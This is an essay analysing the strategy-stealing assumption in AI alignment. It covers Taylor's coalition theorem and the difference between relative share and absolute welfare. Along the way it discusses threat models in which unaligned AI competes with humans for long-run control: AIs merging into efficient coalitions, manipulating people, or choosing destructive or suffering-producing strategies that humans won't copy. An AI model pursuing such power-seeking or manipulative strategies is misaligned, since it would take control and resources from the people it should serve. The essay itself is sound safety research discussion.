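# Does strategy-stealing protect welfare, or only relative share?

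## What the strategy-stealing assumption says

The strategy-stealing assumption is roughly that, in competition for control of the long-run future, people with AI working faithfully for them can do as well, for their size, as any rival, including hostile AI systems. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano named the idea and gave it its usual wording in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He wanted a premise that people could use to defend a way of building AI, by showing that it leads to an acceptable outcome if the assumption holds. The assumption is attractive because people who start out with most of the resources would only need AI about as good as a hostile system.

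The assumption concerns each party's share of the total, not the size of the total. A little game theory helps to distinguish the two.

### A proof about board games

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, the study of finite two-player games in which the players take turns and both see everything. The standard example is Hex, in which Red and Blue take turns colouring hexagons on a symmetric board. Red wants a connected path from top to bottom, and Blue wants one from left to right. When the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so the game has no draws.

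The mathematician John Nash observed that the first player in Hex must have a winning strategy. Bodwin and Grossman (2019) sketch the proof in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could colour any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. If the strategy ever called for that hexagon, the first player would colour another arbitrary one, since an extra hexagon never hurts. Both players would then have a guaranteed win in the same game, which is impossible. So the second player has no winning strategy, and because somebody has to win, the first player has one.

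The proof works only if the game is symmetric and an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. It fails for chess, which has positions, called zugzwang, where the player to move would rather pass.

The proof assumes that the "stolen" strategy exists in order to show that it doesn't, so no player copies or even watches an opponent. The proof also doesn't identify a winning opening move. Bodwin and Grossman proved that finding a best first move is PSPACE-hard in general for two broad classes of games to which such arguments apply, one of which includes Hex. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Particular games in these classes can be much easier, but a player can know that a winning move exists and have no practical way of finding it.

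### The same idea with AI

Christiano opens with an example. Unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then end up, in expectation, serving things that humans like. To get there, divide the humans into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties are in the same position, and by symmetry each should end up with a hundredth of the influence. (Jessica Taylor proved a result of this kind for a class of abstract games in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*.)

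The strategy-stealing assumption says that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

The assumption is looser than the Hex proof. In Hex the borrowed strategy is only used to derive a contradiction, whereas here the rival has a real plan and the humans have to find and carry out one of their own. That seems to be a problem, since knowing that a good move exists is different from finding it. Wei Dai, a frequent critic of the idea, raised a version of this worry in the comments under Christiano's post, where he said the aligned AI might be unable to observe or understand what the unaligned one is doing. Christiano answered that he imagined the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find its strategy, rather than observing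 its rival and copying it. Dai asked why one wouldn't call that "strategy matching", which would have been a less confusing name. Copying, in this sense, means answering a rival's strategy with the same strategy, in proportion to one's resources, however one found it.

Ordinary ways of gathering resources are easy to copy. Christiano notes that an aligned AI can run the same business as an unaligned one and put the money in a different bank account. But if someone gains by working mainly with people who share their values, others can copy that strategy only if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy a minority but not the reverse.

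"Aligned" has a narrow meaning here. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys you apples in the mistaken belief that you like them, when you prefer oranges, is aligned with you. So alignment alone is not enough to make the assumption hold, because a perfectly aligned AI could still lose to a rival that is better at the job.

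Without alignment, though, the assumption fails, and Christiano thinks this is the most important way it could fail. If every sufficiently smart AI ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent plan for a person who wanted paperclips, but people with other goals would have no equivalent plan.

The other technical term, flexible influence, means resources and power whose use people can decide later, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. A system with one fixed goal can commit everything to that goal from the start. Rohin Shah remarked in a summary of the post that one might therefore conclude that aligned AI has to be better than unaligned AI just to keep up. The hope is that good plans for a fixed goal translate into plans for acquiring things that are useful for almost any goal, such as money or computing hardware.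 Some plans won't translate, and Christiano gives the example of a parliament with obscure rules, where a clever manoeuvre favours one set of values without producing anything others could use.

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He concludes that it "isn't really true", but is close enough to the truth that one can mostly act as if it were and then study the failures. He also doubts that a large majority would need to rely on copying, since it can often just stop a minority from doing something bad.

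### Share and total

"A similar amount" means similar to what other groups get in the same competition, not to what a group had at the start or would have had if nobody had fought. Suppose the AI's strategy brings it one unit of something valuable. Under the assumption, each of the 99 human groups gets about one unit too. If the competition is ruinous and the AI gets only a tenth of a unit, each human group gets about a tenth, and the assumption is just as true.

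A group's share is the fraction of all resources or influence that it ends up with, and the total is the amount there is to share once the competition is over. The group's absolute welfare is what it ends up with, measured by its own values. In the simplest models, this is the share times the total, so a group with a 99% share has a welfare of 99 if the total is 100 but only 9.9 if the total is 10.

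The multiplication is a simplification, because a group may also care what others do with their part of the universe, and it may value ten times the resources much less than ten times as highly. People who want a comfortable life for a fixed number of descendants might hardly notice the difference between 99 and 9.9, but those who want as many good lives as possible would lose nine tenths of what they hoped for.

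The word "influence" makes it easy to miss the difference between relative share and welfare. Influence is often relative, like voting power, so everyone's fractions add up to 100% whatever happens to the world. But a competitor can use up resources. Doing so only to win a larger share from others is called burning, and it can leave everyone's fraction of influence unchanged.

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Dai pointed out that people also used "strategy-stealing assumption" for a stronger claim than the narrow one about capturing influence. The stronger claim adds that the universe and our values are such that capturing this influence leads to an acceptable outcome. Dai thought that both he and Christiano had switched between the two. Someone can accept the narrow claim and reject the stronger one. Christiano has reasons to expect a retained share of influence to be worth a lot,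 but they are additional premises about the world that do not follow from the ability to copy strategies.

### When the total can change

Whether the difference between share and total matters depends on the kind of game. In a zero-sum game, such as chess or poker, one player's gain equals the other's loss. A unit-sum game, in which each player gets a share of zero or more and the shares add up to 1, is nearly the same. Subtracting an equal part of the total from every player's share makes it zero-sum, so a two-player split of 0.7 and 0.3 becomes a gain of 0.2 and a loss of 0.2. Taylor's result is about unit-sum games, so the total is fixed by definition. Lukas Finnveden noted in a later comment on Christiano's post that Taylor's argument needs a zero-sum game and that the real world is not zero-sum.

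In a negative-sum contest, the players finish with less between them than they had, or could have had. For example, suppose two heirs dispute an estate of 100. If each pays lawyers 20 and the court splits the estate evenly, each ends up with 30. Each heir's share is still half, but the total has fallen from 100 to 60.

Neither heir has to be stupid for this to happen. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, as in the best-known example, the Prisoners' Dilemma. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two players each choose between two actions, which we can call holding back and grabbing. If both hold back, each gets 2. If one grabs while the other holds back, the grabber gets 3 and the other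 gets nothing. If both grab, each gets 1. Whatever the other player does, each player gets more by grabbing (3 rather than 2, or 1 rather than 0), so both grab and each gets 1, though each would have got 2 if both had held back.

Standard game theory does not allow adding these numbers together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a payoff expresses one player's evaluation of the outcomes, and that comparing it with another player's payoff has no meaning. The addition makes sense if the numbers are units of some resource that both players want. The total then falls from 4 to 2, while each player's share remains one half. Copying protects a player's share here, because a player who answers grabbing with grabbing keeps half, while a player who does not gets nothing.

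Economists call an outcome efficient when no change could benefit one party without harming another. Both players grabbing is an equilibrium but is not efficient, since both would gain if both held back. Efficiency guarantees neither equality nor the highest total, however. If one player grabs 3 and the other gets nothing, the outcome is efficient because any change would leave the grabber with less, yet the split is completely lopsided and the total is below 4. In a unit-sum game every outcome is efficient, because one player can gain only what another loses. Waste cannot occur in such a game, so a theorem about unit-sum games gives no assurance against waste.

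### Four possible results

A group that enters a competition can keep or lose its share of the total, and the total can be kept or shrink. Both are matters of degree, and a total that grows counts as kept. For example, if a group starts with 99% of a total of 100, its absolute welfare is 99. If its share falls to 50% while the total stays at 100, its welfare falls to 50. If it keeps its 99% share but the total falls to 10, its welfare falls to 9.9. If both fall, its welfare is 5.

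| | Total kept (100) | Total lost (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Share kept (99%) | 99 | 9.9 |
| Share lost (50%) | 50 | 5 |

The opening example encourages hope for the top-left outcome. A group can end up in the bottom left without anyone destroying anything. In Christiano's example, an AI that spends everything it has on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of what they have, might go from 1% of the influence to something like 10%. The heirs with their lawyers and the two players who both grab are in the top right. In the bottom right, a rival uses a method that the group cannot match and that also destroys part of what they are competing for.

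The group can be better off with a smaller share. It is about five times better off with half of everything than with nearly all of a tenth. With the total intact, its share could drop to 9.9% before the group was as badly off as in the top right, where it has lost no relative influence. Anyone who relies on the strategy-stealing assumption for reassurance about the future therefore has to know which of these four results it rules out.

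## Taylor's theorem on coalitions and the share a majority can secure

The mathematical argument behind the strategy-stealing assumption is a short theorem by Jessica Taylor. She came to it from a puzzle about uncertain beliefs in her earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*. In the puzzle, the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and nobody knows which. People who expect green buy solar panels that absorb green light, and people who expect blue buy panels that absorb blue light. The puzzle is what an AI should buy for a user who hasn't made up their mind.

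Taylor proposed matching the mix of panels that everybody else buys. If 60% of all panels absorb green light, the AI should spend 60% of the user's panel budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. The user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy whichever colour the sun turns, and keeps the same relative power.

The amount of energy can still differ. Say the world has 60 green panels and 40 blue ones, and the user owns 6 of the green and 4 of the blue. If the sun turns green, the user has 6 of the 60 working panels, and if it turns blue, 4 of the 40. The user's share is a tenth either way, but there is less energy to share if the sun turns blue. Taylor wrote that the future of the universe depends mostly on whether anyone can use its resources at all, and on the long-term balance of power between humans and AIs. She deliberately set the first question aside and worked on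 the balance of power, expecting that other problems, such as preventing a global catastrophe, would be easier to solve afterwards.

### The game and the theorem

In Taylor's version of a unit-sum game, n players each choose an action from the same set. Their actions and an unknown fact about the world, X (such as the colour of the sun), determine each player's share of a fixed total of 1, and no share can be negative.

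The game is symmetric if, whenever two players swap actions, they also swap shares and everyone else's share stays the same.

This condition is easy to get wrong when writing it as a formula. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, found a mistaken version in an economics paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, where the formula reshuffles the actions in the wrong direction. Taylor's post makes the same mistake. Ham proved that with three or more players, the mistaken formula holds only if all the players always get the same payoff, which in a unit-sum game would mean 1/n each, whatever they do. The mistake doesn't affect Taylor's proof, because she only swaps one group of players with another, and a swap is the same in both directions.

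A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy assigns a probability to each combination of actions its members could take. The members can therefore randomise jointly. For example, they could toss one coin and all play red on heads and blue on tails.

The second theorem in Taylor's post covers coalitions with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is any whole number greater than 1. Given everyone else's policies, such a coalition has a policy with which it can expect at least (k−1)/k of the shares, whatever X turns out to be. For example, half the players can expect at least half the shares, and 99 players out of 100 can expect at least 99%. Her first theorem is that in some symmetric games any majority can take nearly everything, so no general guarantee of this kind is possible for a minority.

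### The proof

We can treat everyone outside the coalition as a single rival with m members without loss of generality, because several separate rivals are one rival whose members don't coordinate. The rival has at most 1/k of the players, so the coalition has at least (k−1)m members. The coalition can therefore form k−1 groups of m players each, and any players left over can do anything.

Each group then draws its actions independently from the rival's policy. Counting the rival, there are now k groups of the same size following the same policy. Swapping any of these groups with the rival would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so each group has the same expected share as the rival. This is true for every value of X, because X is the same for everybody.

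So the k groups have equal expected shares, and the leftover players can't have a negative share. Since the shares add up to 1, each group's expected share is at most 1/k. The rival is one of these groups, and the coalition gets the rest, which is at least (k−1)/k in expectation.

For example, suppose three players face nine others, and the three toss a coin to decide whether they all play red or all play blue. The nine split into three trios, and each trio tosses its own coin. All four trios are now in the same position, so each expects a quarter, and the nine players together expect three quarters.

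The coalition doesn't have to know X or how the rival's coin landed, and it doesn't have to keep a secret among all its members. Taylor thought this was important because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the other way round. In her proof, members need to coordinate only within groups of the rival's size, so against a lone rival each member can roll separate dice. Other calculations about coalitions require specifying how much the members coordinate. In *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker*, Buck, Babyak and colleagues (2024) studied symmetric games in which all the other players combine against one, and calculated separate values for coalitions with full and partial communication.

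The coalition does have to know the rival's policy. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) gives this as one reason why the theorem only weakly supports Christiano's picture of AI competition. The coalition also has to be able to carry out the policy. This is automatic in the model, because all the players have the same available actions, but one has to assume it in the real world. In the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai concluded that this was why Christiano had called strategy-stealing an assumption.

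### The player left over

A commenter under Taylor's post suggested that the theorem is less significant than it seems. A unit-sum game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the theorem looks like the dull fact that a majority can always avoid a loss. Taylor agreed that her coalition can expect only a fraction proportional to its size, and she called this unsurprising. The commenter then corrected the earlier claim, noting that a majority can lose a symmetric zero-sum game.

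Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, found the counterexample while thinking about Taylor's result. A reader suggested to him the simple version used here. Five players each pick red or blue. Those who picked the more popular colour pay 1 each, and those who picked the rarer colour split the money equally. Three of the players form one coalition and the other two form another.

The pair picks one red and one blue. If the three all pick blue, the red member of the pair collects 4 and the blue member pays 1, so the pair gains 3 and the three lose 3. The three do better if they split, for example with two on blue and one on red. Then the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players collect 1.5 each, so the pair gains 0.5 and the three lose 0.5. The three can't do better than this, even if they see the pair's choice before making their own.

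The same thing happens if they follow the recipe in Taylor's proof. Two of the three copy the pair, one on red and one on blue, and make the same gain of 0.5. The third has no partner, so whichever colour this player picks becomes the more popular one. The player then loses 1, which is more than the other two have won. One reader remarked that the three are handicapped by being an odd number, not by being a majority. With seven players in the same game, a coalition of four can beat a coalition of three. Armstrong added that two of the three could desert and form a second pair, leaving the third to bear the whole loss. Taylor's guarantee applies to the coalition as a whole, so an individual member can still end up with nothing.

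Adding 1 to every player's result and dividing by five turns the colour game into a unit-sum game. The players with the rarer colour then split a prize of 1, and the others get nothing. At most two of the five players can have the rarer colour, and one of those with it always belongs to the pair. So the pair gets at least half the prize, and the other three, who are 60% of the players, can get at most 50% of it.

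Taylor's theorem gives a coalition with 60% of the players exactly 50%, since 60% is more than a half but less than two thirds. That makes her bound sharp, so nobody could prove a better one for all such games. Armstrong generalised the game to more colours, where the gap between a majority's size and its share can be slightly wider. Suppose 34 players face 67, with 34 colours to choose from, and each of the 34 takes a different colour. With only 101 players, the least popular colours have at most two takers each, one of whom is from the 34, so the smaller side again gets at least half, even though the larger side has just over 66% of the players.

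A share "proportional to its size" must therefore be rounded down to a half, two thirds, three quarters and so on. The rounding makes little difference to a large majority. If 985 players face 15, they can form 65 groups of 15 with ten players left over, and the theorem gives them 98.48% where exact proportion would be 98.5%. In Christiano's example of 99 parties against one, nobody is left over, so no rounding is needed. The colour game therefore shows a real limit on the theorem but is only a weak objection to how he uses it.

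### Without a fixed total

The fixed total is a more serious limitation. In a discussion titled *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, Dai wrote that the idea's popularity puzzled him because the world in general, and technological races in particular, are obviously not zero-sum. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Dai had mentioned as an example, replied that for people who care mainly about resources in the long run, the situation would be mostly unit-sum if alignment were more or less completely solved. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical catastrophe that would destroy everything it reached. Another participant thought it useful to ask, whenever a situation isn't zero-sum, exactly why it isn't and how much that changes.

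Taylor's post doesn't cover this case, but her proof still works with one change.

The argument also works if the payoffs add up to a total that depends on X and on what the players do, as long as the symmetry still holds and nobody gets less than zero. The coalition forms its k−1 groups and copies the rival as before. Swapping a group with the rival still changes none of the probabilities, so all k groups have the same expected payoff, e. If the leftover players' expected payoff is L, the expected total is ke + L. Since L isn't negative, the rival's expected payoff is at most 1/k of the expected total. The coalition gets the rest, which is at least (k−1)/k of the expected total.

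The total in this result is the total when the coalition copies its rival. If the rival's policy is wasteful, nearly everyone follows a wasteful policy, and the coalition gets its fraction of whatever survives. The proof does not relate that amount to what there would have been if the coalition had acted differently.

A guarantee about absolute amounts would also require a lower bound on the total. For example, if universal copying could never destroy more than a tenth of the original resources, 99 players out of 100 could together count on at least 99% of the remaining nine tenths, or 89.1% of the original total. Such a bound depends on the particular contest and doesn't follow from symmetry.

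The result also depends on the rule against negative payoffs. Without it, the leftover members might have losses, as the odd player does in Armstrong's game, and the coalition could then get less than even its fraction.

### One raider among a hundred

An invented example shows how much share and total can diverge. A hundred equal players have 100 units to divide, and each can raid or refrain. Each raider destroys 0.9 units and gets twice as much of what is left as each player who refrains. The game is symmetric and no payoff is negative, so the extended theorem applies, with k = 100.

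| | Total | Share of the 99 | Units held by the 99 | Units held by the other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody raids | 100 | 99% | 99 | 1 |
| One player raids | 99.1 | 98.0% | 97.1 | 1.96 |
| Everybody raids | 10 | 99% | 9.9 | 0.1 |

When one player raids and the other 99 refrain, the raider gains 0.96 units and the others lose 1.86 in total. If the 99 copy the raid, all players have equal shares again and the coalition returns to exactly 99%, as the theorem requires. The coalition regains one percentage point of share but loses about nine tenths of what it held.

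Copying on a smaller scale doesn't help either. If just one of the 99 raids in return, the coalition's share rises very slightly, to 98.04%, but its holdings drop from 97.1 units to 96.3. In a game played once, the 99 do best by not retaliating.

They can do that only because they choose together. For a player acting alone, raiding nearly doubles the payoff whatever the others do, from 1 to 1.96 if nobody else raids and from about 0.055 to 0.1 if everybody else does. Without a coalition, all hundred players would raid, as in a Prisoners' Dilemma.

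Lukas Finnveden's comment on Christiano's post, *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, describes the general version of this problem. Small groups have less reason than large ones to contribute to public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they helped provide them. Small groups benefit just as much from what the large groups contribute, so they may end up with a disproportionate fraction of the resources. In the raiding game, the public good is restraint. A lone raider bears only about 2% of the damage it does, while the 99 would bear nearly all the damage from their own raids.

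If the game is repeated, however, players who tolerate a raid eventually receive less each round than they would have by copying it. Suppose there are 100 new units to divide every round, and each player's weight in the division is what that player received in the round before, doubled for anyone who raids. With a single raider, the ratio of the raider's share to the other 99 players' combined share starts at 1 to 99 and doubles every round. After seven rounds it is 128 to 99, so the raider gets more than all the others combined. The 99 receive 43 units in the seventh round and 8.7 in the tenth, which is less than the 9.9 they would have had in every round if they had copied from the start.

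Refusing to copy still yields much more over those ten rounds, about 600 units against 99 for copying. But the income of the 99 then falls to almost nothing. Their holdings never grow much beyond 609 units, and a coalition that copied from the beginning would overtake that figure in the sixty-second round. The 99 could also refrain at first and start raiding later. That would keep the odds from changing further, but it wouldn't recover the share they had already lost. If the 99 can stop the raider, as Christiano thinks a large majority often could, they don't have to choose between these losses.

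### Copying from a different position

In the raiding game, it is clear what copying means because everyone has the same two options and is in the same position. Taylor ends her post with the caveat that in real life the best way to gain resources depends on one's situation, such as one's location, while the actions in her model don't vary with the situation. She suggests thinking of each "action" as a method for turning one's circumstances into a plan for gathering resources.

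Sometimes the translation is easy. Before the colour game, the same reader had proposed to Armstrong a game in which five people each name a partner, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair pays a dollar to everyone else. Two players who name each other beat the other three. Armstrong objected that this game isn't symmetric under the definition, because the actions refer to particular people. If player 1 names player 2 and player 3 copies this literally, player 3 gains nothing. To copy the strategy, two of the losing three have to name each other.

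In other games the players' positions differ in a way that makes literal copying harmful. Ham's example is Matching Pennies, where two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Ham notes that the game is clearly fair even though it fails the usual test of symmetry. If the player who wants a match always shows heads, an opponent who copies this loses every time. The opponent should show tails, but must understand how the two positions differ to see why.

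Differences in goals, as well as differences in position, can hinder strategy-stealing. Evan Hubinger, also an AI safety researcher, proposed in *operationalizing compatibility with strategy stealing* that a training method is compatible with strategy-stealing only if the systems it produces are about equally good at pursuing each of the goals people might want to give them. As for position, Taylor saw no obvious way to interpret another agent's policy so that someone in different circumstances could copy it, and she left the problem open.

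## Christiano's step from share to welfare

Taylor's theorem shows at most that a large majority can keep its share. Christiano makes a few further claims in *The strategy-stealing assumption* to argue that keeping this share leads to a good future. He starts from a picture he admits is crude, in which the long-run outcome depends on how much influence each set of preferences has and on which outcomes are realizable, meaning that somebody could bring them about.

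Christiano expects groups with different preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually. He also thinks that what people do today hardly changes which outcomes are achievable, except by causing extinction. If both claims are right, the only open question is which efficient outcome comes about, and that depends on influence. A group with 99% of the influence can then hope for roughly 99% of a total that is about as large as it could have been.

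### Which premise matters most

Christiano thinks the realizable outcomes are nearly fixed because they depend mostly on distant stars, which nobody can influence yet. He grants that people who colonize space sooner will reach more resources. But astronomical events take "millions of millennia", while our decisions move the start of colonization by decades. A delay of fifty years is 0.000005% of a billion years, so it reduces the resources we can reach very little.

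That seems plausible, but it only concerns what is possible. The two heirs could have split their estate of 100 evenly at the start, but they still lost 40 of it to lawyers. Christiano's claim is also about present actions, so it doesn't cover resources that competitors might use up racing each other through space in the far future.

Only the premise about efficiency rules out this kind of loss. The part of the argument about how much people get, rather than what fraction, therefore depends on that premise.

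Efficiency could even make a group better off than its share suggests. Suppose two groups each own 50 bright stars and 50 dim ones, but one can use only bright stars and the other only dim ones. Each group has half of what it wants. If they swap, each gets all of it without owning more stars than before. Christiano expects opportunities for this kind of trade, and they are a reason for optimism about a future with many different values.

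Extinction needs separate treatment because even a 99% share is worth nothing if everyone is dead. Copying a strategy doesn't protect against extinction and can make it more likely. If each party that adopts a profitable strategy creates an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, and all hundred parties adopt it, the chance that anyone survives is about 37%. Each party's expected share, if they survive, is still a hundredth.

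### Is coordination easy?

Christiano argues that we should expect agents to avoid inefficient outcomes, because if an outcome is inefficient, there are changes that every agent would prefer. He adds that this is "not obvious, especially in light of bargaining failures".

The hedge is the most important part of the post for the question of welfare. The players in the Prisoners' Dilemma could escape it only if they agreed to hold back and had some reason to trust each other to keep the agreement. If there were more than two possible outcomes, they would also have to agree on how to divide the gains, and people who all want a deal can still fail to reach one because each holds out for better terms.

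In the comments under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai objected that anyone who expects efficient outcomes assumes the parties will coordinate easily, given enough time. He thought coordination could be easy or hard, especially hard on a cosmic scale, and cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard. His objection is that Christiano needs a premise he hasn't argued for, which seems right, since Christiano had more or less admitted it.

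The word "eventually" is a further problem, because rational parties might come to terms only after most of the damage is done. Suppose the heirs settle after each has spent 15 on lawyers, and they split the remaining 70. Their settlement is efficient given what is left, but they have still lost 30 between them.

In a comment on his summary of the post, Rohin Shah thought people would probably keep at least 99% of the resources if they had solved alignment, started with control of 99% and weren't fighting among themselves. The last condition is again about coordination, and Shah's conclusion is only about control of resources. He was also a little confused about how we would get into this situation, because he usually worried about people deploying unaligned AI without having solved alignment.

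### Eleven ways to fail

Christiano lists these possible failures: people can't align AI; values drift from one generation to the next; institutions pursue their own agendas; humans are easy to kill; humans are easy to manipulate; some values are easier to argue for than others; bargaining favours some values, for instance through threats; reckless agents take risks that others won't; some agents coordinate better than others; some of our influence may run through simulations; and people care about things other than the long run.

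In 2020, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of the eleven by their causes, placing some under more than one. The last column here shows that his groups match the distinction between share and total fairly well, although he wasn't sorting by it.

| Finnveden's cause | Christiano's failures | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Influence is easier to gather for some goals than for others | Unaligned AI, institutions, unequal persuasion, unequal coordination, and partly human fragility and manipulation | Share |
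| The contest isn't zero-sum | Bargaining and recklessness | Share and total |
| People want more than long-run influence | Human fragility, the dangers of persuasion, other preferences | Share, or the quality of life of those who defend it |
| Left out of his scheme | Drift between generations, simulations | Share in the case of drift, unclear for simulations |

Most of the list is about share. For example, if large organizations work much better when they chase short-term metrics, people who want something harder to measure will lose share to those organizations. Drift between generations is similar. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, and Christiano considers this the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed historically. It worries him less than the other kinds of drift, partly because he is inclined to do for later generations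 what earlier ones did for his. He also saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, which would make the handover from one generation to the next optional.

Because people want things besides resources, their absolute welfare can fall even when their share times the total stays the same. Christiano notes that if it becomes very easy to manipulate people, they can defend themselves by talking to others only in extremely controlled settings. They would keep their resources, and nobody would have destroyed anything, but many of them would hate living like that.

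Coordination problems can reduce either a group's share or the total, depending on who has them. Christiano imagines unaligned AIs with simple, explicit goals merging into a very efficient coalition, while humans can't form 99 equally efficient ones and so lose share. If coordination is equally hard for everyone, shares may stay the same while the total falls.

Christiano thinks this is solvable. People who can't agree on how to use shared resources could hold a lottery for them, which leaves everyone's expected share unchanged and lets the winner decide alone. They could also divide the proceeds, or vote to forbid certain uses. He concedes that many such schemes work much better among people who trust each other or want similar things. Dai meant Hanson's point about governance as a reply to this part of the post too.

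The remaining two of the eleven problems are bargaining and recklessness, the only ones Finnveden traced to the contest not being zero-sum. Christiano is least sure about bargaining. He has no strong view of how severe the problem is and "could imagine it being a big deal".

Christiano is more relaxed about recklessness, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident, though he adds that this depends on current technology and could change. This is a rather odd reassurance about the total, because it makes accidents a small part of the danger by making deliberate destruction a large part. Dai pointed out that the post didn't list deliberate destruction as a separate concern, even though some humans would like to end all life to eliminate suffering. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and that this might be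 worth listing separately.

### An approximation to what?

Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption is false but close enough to the truth, though he says he has no clean argument for this. He treats strategy-stealing as a plausible default, and expects that someone who found enough ways for it to fail would eventually stop treating it as one.

In a poll on the page of *The strategy-stealing assumption*, most of the 23 respondents doubted that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act on. The median probability was 28%, and only four people went above 50%. Finnveden gave 21%. The respondents chose to take part, so the poll shows doubt among readers interested in the idea but is weak evidence of opinion in the field.

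How good an approximation is depends on what one wants to estimate. A group that expects 99% of the influence and gets 97% has estimated its share very well, but it may have estimated its welfare very badly.

The verdict matters to Christiano because it lets him set a lower goal for alignment research. Researchers would only have to make sure AI is compatible with strategy-stealing, so that people who use aligned AI don't fall behind those who use something else. Nobody would have to tell the AI what a good future looks like, because people can work that out later with the influence they have kept. He calls the lower goal an important part of why he thinks alignment is solvable, and leaves the other failures to technical fixes or "some kind of coordination".

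This seems a sensible way to divide the work, but researchers could fully achieve the lower goal and still see most of the total wasted, because that goal doesn't include preventing waste.

### Dai's two readings

Dai's question about what the assumption covers began as a complaint about the word "assumption". He thought Christiano was actually recommending the goal of making strategy-stealing possible. That would be a good goal only if it wasn't too hard to reach and would give us most of what we want. Otherwise it might be better to seek a decisive lead and prevent unaligned AI from arising, or to get the world's governments to do so together.

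Christiano replied that he did mean a premise, which one could use to argue that a particular AI design would lead to an OK outcome. Dai then asked whether he meant the narrow premise about capturing influence or the stronger one, which adds that this influence leads to an OK outcome. Dai guessed the stronger. Christiano didn't answer in that thread, but Dai's guess must be right for any argument of the form Christiano described, because a premise about influence alone can't establish that the outcome is OK.

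In other comments, Dai suggested that the best way to gather resources might involve running computations that suffer. A hostile AI might even choose such a method because others would be unwilling to copy it. People who did copy it would keep their share of resources but fill part of the world with suffering. Christiano wasn't sure that an AI could do this deliberately, but the same problem would arise without any intent if the most efficient method happened to involve suffering.

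In another of Dai's examples, some important decisions may have to come early, as measured by how much computation people have done rather than by the calendar. A race for resources uses up computation, so people who put off these decisions until the race is over may leave them too late. Finnveden replied that only thinking relevant to the decisions should count. He had in mind bargains with other civilizations, for which research into cooling computers, for example, would be harmless.

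Dai also considered a case in which an unaligned AI gets resources it needs by using up resources that humans need, and the aligned AI copies this before anyone has worked out what humans want. He withdrew the example because Christiano had meant strategy-stealing to be temporary, lasting only until people knew more and ending before they reached most of the universe's resources. This is a fair defence, and it limits the harm that copying can do in the meantime. It doesn't help if the interim period ends in extinction, or if the harmful part of the competition comes afterwards.

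People also have to use their influence well. Christiano said he was worried about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to damage it. For instance, they might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed sensible at the time.

### Is the future nearly unit-sum?

Dai returned to the subject in a short April 2026 post, complaining that technological races are plainly not zero-sum. Greenblatt thought the situation would be mostly unit-sum once alignment was solved, at least for people who care about long-run resources, but added that people might have to do very unpleasant things to defend themselves, such as staying in a bunker to avoid engineered diseases while limiting their exposure to outside ideas.

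Dai replied that the total could change in several ways. Colonists might burn resources to claim territory, wars might destroy part of what they were fought over, and value might not be proportional to resources.

The last of these applies even if nobody destroys anything. Dai's example was black holes, which could absorb the waste heat from computation. The entropy a black hole can hold grows with the square of its mass, so one large black hole is more useful for this than many small ones with the same total mass. Suppose that the value of matter grew with the square of its mass, and that a hundred parties each owned a hundredth of the matter. If they all kept their matter apart, they would together get 1% of the value it would have in one place. If 99 of them pooled theirs, those 99 would get about 98%. So the contest is far from unit-sum in value, even though it is exactly unit-sum in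 matter.

Greenblatt thought heavy burning was possible but pretty unlikely. He expected negotiation to be particularly easy because he doubted that many of the parties would have strongly locust-like values, which favour expansion and consumption for their own sake. He also guessed that they would burn only a small fraction of the resources even without negotiating, though he said he hadn't looked into this seriously and might be totally wrong.

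Dai replied that if people avoid burning only because they negotiate, the underlying game still isn't zero-sum, and the theory behind strategy-stealing doesn't apply to it. He knew of no result showing that strategy-stealing approximately holds whenever negotiation is easy. In a small game he made up for the post, the players reach an efficient outcome and nobody does anything risky, but the more cautious player surrenders because the other is willing to gamble.

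Greenblatt and Dai could both be right, because their claims are partly about different things. Greenblatt's is mainly about how much would actually be lost. If he is right, the total survives more or less intact, which answers most of the worry about waste. Dai's is about what the parties could do to each other, which can change each party's share of the total even if they never do it.

Taylor's theorem doesn't settle the matter in Greenblatt's favour either. A guarantee about absolute amounts needs a lower bound on the total that holds for every policy the rival could choose, including unlikely ones. Exceptions such as vacuum decay may hardly matter in a forecast if they are unlikely, but a single available strategy that destroys everything reduces the lower bound to zero.

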